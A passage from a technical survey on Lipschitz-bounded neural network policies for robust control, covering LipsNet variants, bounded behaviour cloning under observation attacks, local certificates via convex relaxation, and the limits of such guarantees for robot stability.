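LipsNet can still reduce oscillation in the actions in practice. Christmann and colleagues trained PPO policies with nine random seeds on simulated tasks and ran some of them on a real four-legged robot. Their best method, which combined LipsNet with a smoothness penalty, improved the smoothness score by 26.8% over plain PPO and lowered performance by at most 2.8% on any task. They state that they measured oscillation in the actions, not the smoothness of the policy's mapping.

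*LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the division. Its network first filters the observations, using trainable weights to suppress the frequencies where noise dominates, and then passes them to a controller. Training penalises the controller's Jacobian norm, which *FlipNet* (2025), a submission with the same design, describes as an approximation of the Lipschitz constant. But Jordan and Dimakis proved that the constant is the largest Jacobian norm anywhere in a region, and the norm at a sampled point can be much smaller. LipsNet++, like the training penalties, therefore doesn't guarantee a limit across the region. Its filter can reduce fast noise but can't remove a constant bias, because the bias looks like a real change in the state.

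### Imitation with a chosen bound

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, apply row-sum normalisation to policies that learn from demonstrations. They call their network LipsNet too, but it is unrelated to the division method. If cᵢ is the row-sum limit of layer i and L the target, they add to the training loss

λ × max(c₁c₂…cₙ − L, 0)

where λ is a weight. The term is zero once the product falls to L, so training has no reason to smooth the policy further. It only steers the product towards L, but the product of the final limits is a valid ℓ∞ bound even if it misses the target.

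The table shows average returns for deterministic policies that copied TD3 experts, under attacks with a budget of 0.03. The attacks come from a network trained to change the policy's action as much as possible.

| Task (target L) | Plain: exact | Plain: attacked | SR²L: attacked | Bounded: exact | Bounded: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (50) | 3,340 | 889 | 873 | 3,330 | 1,094 |
| Walker2d (30) | 4,378 | 1,394 | 1,379 | 4,370 | 2,268 |
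| Humanoid (5) | 5,399 | 2,348 | 2,430 | 5,313 | 3,548 |

The bounds barely reduced return when readings were exact and improved it under attack, though returns on Walker2d varied by more than 1,500 between episodes. Hopper improved least, which fits its loose bound. That bound allows an error of 0.03 to change each motor's action by as much as 1.5, out of a range of 2. When Wu and colleagues set L too low, the policies copied the expert less accurately and earned lower returns even without noise.

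The scores under attack are not guaranteed minimums. For example, the Robust Sarsa attack did not lower the return on Walker2d in these tests, although it had removed most of a PPO policy's return in earlier work.

### Certificates for individual readings

One can also compute a guarantee for an unconstrained network, one reading at a time. The computation starts with all possible errors in the reading and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take. Convex relaxation, which Zhang and colleagues used in training, does this by enclosing each activation function with straight lines.

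The size of the resulting bound depends on the method. Take a network that computes max(0, s) twice and subtracts one copy from the other, so that its output is always zero. For an error of at most 0.1 around s = 0:

| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 0.2 |
| Separate range for each neuron | 0.1 |
| Best enclosing lines | 0.05 |
| True value | 0 |

Separate ranges don't capture how the two neurons move together. The lines capture part of this, and they are exact for any ReLU whose input can't change sign within the budget.

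Local certificates can be much tighter than global ones because they use the slope near one reading. For the earlier policy tanh(3s₁ − 4s₂), the global constant of 5 limits the change in action to 0.5 for an ℓ2 error of 0.1, but where 3s₁ − 4s₂ = 2, the same error can change the action by at most 0.059. A robot could compute such a limit while it runs. If the error is at most ε, the true state lies within ε of the reading, so a certificate centred on the reading covers it.

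A failed attack gives no such upper limit, since the search may have missed the worst error. Zhang and colleagues tried both attacks and certificates on DQN policies in Pong, with errors of up to 1/255 on each pixel. One policy, trained against gradient-based attacks, kept its perfect score of 21 under a ten-step attack, but relaxation could not certify any of its actions. The relaxation may have been too loose, so this doesn't show that a successful attack exists, but neither result rules one out.

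### What a bound of 4 guarantees

Suppose a policy has a global ℓ2 bound of 4 and the sensor error has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.05. Then

‖μ(s + δ) − μ(s)‖₂ ≤ 4 × 0.05 = 0.2

This limit holds in every state and for every direction of error, including directions the training data doesn't cover. For the two sensors that always agree, it requires √(k² + (k − 1)²) ≤ 4, which limits k to about 3.3 even without data on disagreeing sensors. A spike of height 1 must have a half-width of at least 0.25, so the network cannot produce the very narrow spikes that training could miss.

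The guarantee weakens as errors grow. For an action between −1 and 1, it no longer restricts the action once the error reaches 0.5, because the limit on the change in the action then equals the full range. A sensor that fails completely can easily cause an error that large.

The limit also depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on the humanoid's 376 readings allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.97, which raises the limit from 0.2 to 3.9. An ℓ∞ bound of 4 would still limit the change in each motor's action to 0.2.

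Most policies also rescale their inputs and outputs outside the bounded network. In *TACO* (2025), a system for acrobatic flight, the bound for a policy with L layers is

k^L × ‖K_in‖ × ‖K_out‖

where k is the limit for each layer and the other two factors are the norms of the input and output scaling. Suppose the pendulum's controller divides the angle by its standard deviation of 0.1 rad and multiplies the network's output by 2 N m. A network bound of 4 then allows a slope of 80 N m per radian, so an angle error of 0.05 rad could use the motor's entire range. A reading that hardly varied in training has a tiny standard deviation, which makes the physical slope larger still. The bound must therefore include the scaling that the deployed controller actually uses.

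Limiting how much the action can change also does not limit the lost return. A policy that always outputs zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it lets the pendulum fall. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the return that a deterministic policy loses to observation errors, but the bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, and Lipschitz constants of 1 for both the reward and the transition probabilities, an action change of 0.2 gives a possible loss of 2,000, while the largest possible return is 100.

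The theorem also requires the probabilities of the next states to change gradually with the action. In a simulator without randomness, each action leads to a single next state, and two slightly different actions usually lead to different states, so the constant that bounds this change is infinite. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the simulated robots in the paper's own experiments.

A guarantee about the whole feedback loop also requires information about the robot. Zhou and colleagues use a bounded network to correct the commands sent to a quadrotor that balances a pendulum. They prove that the system stays stable if the network's constant is below 1/G, where G is an upper bound on how strongly the robot's state responds to its commands. The proof applies only to robots that are already stable without the network. It doesn't cover the cart from the feedback example, which has no finite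 G because a constant push moves it ever further away.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains a controller together with a control-Lyapunov function, the kind of distance measure in Sontag's theorem, and then verifies the result. The method subtracts a bounded network's output at the target from its output at every state. This makes the value at the target exactly zero, as the stability proof requires, and leaves the Lipschitz bound unchanged.
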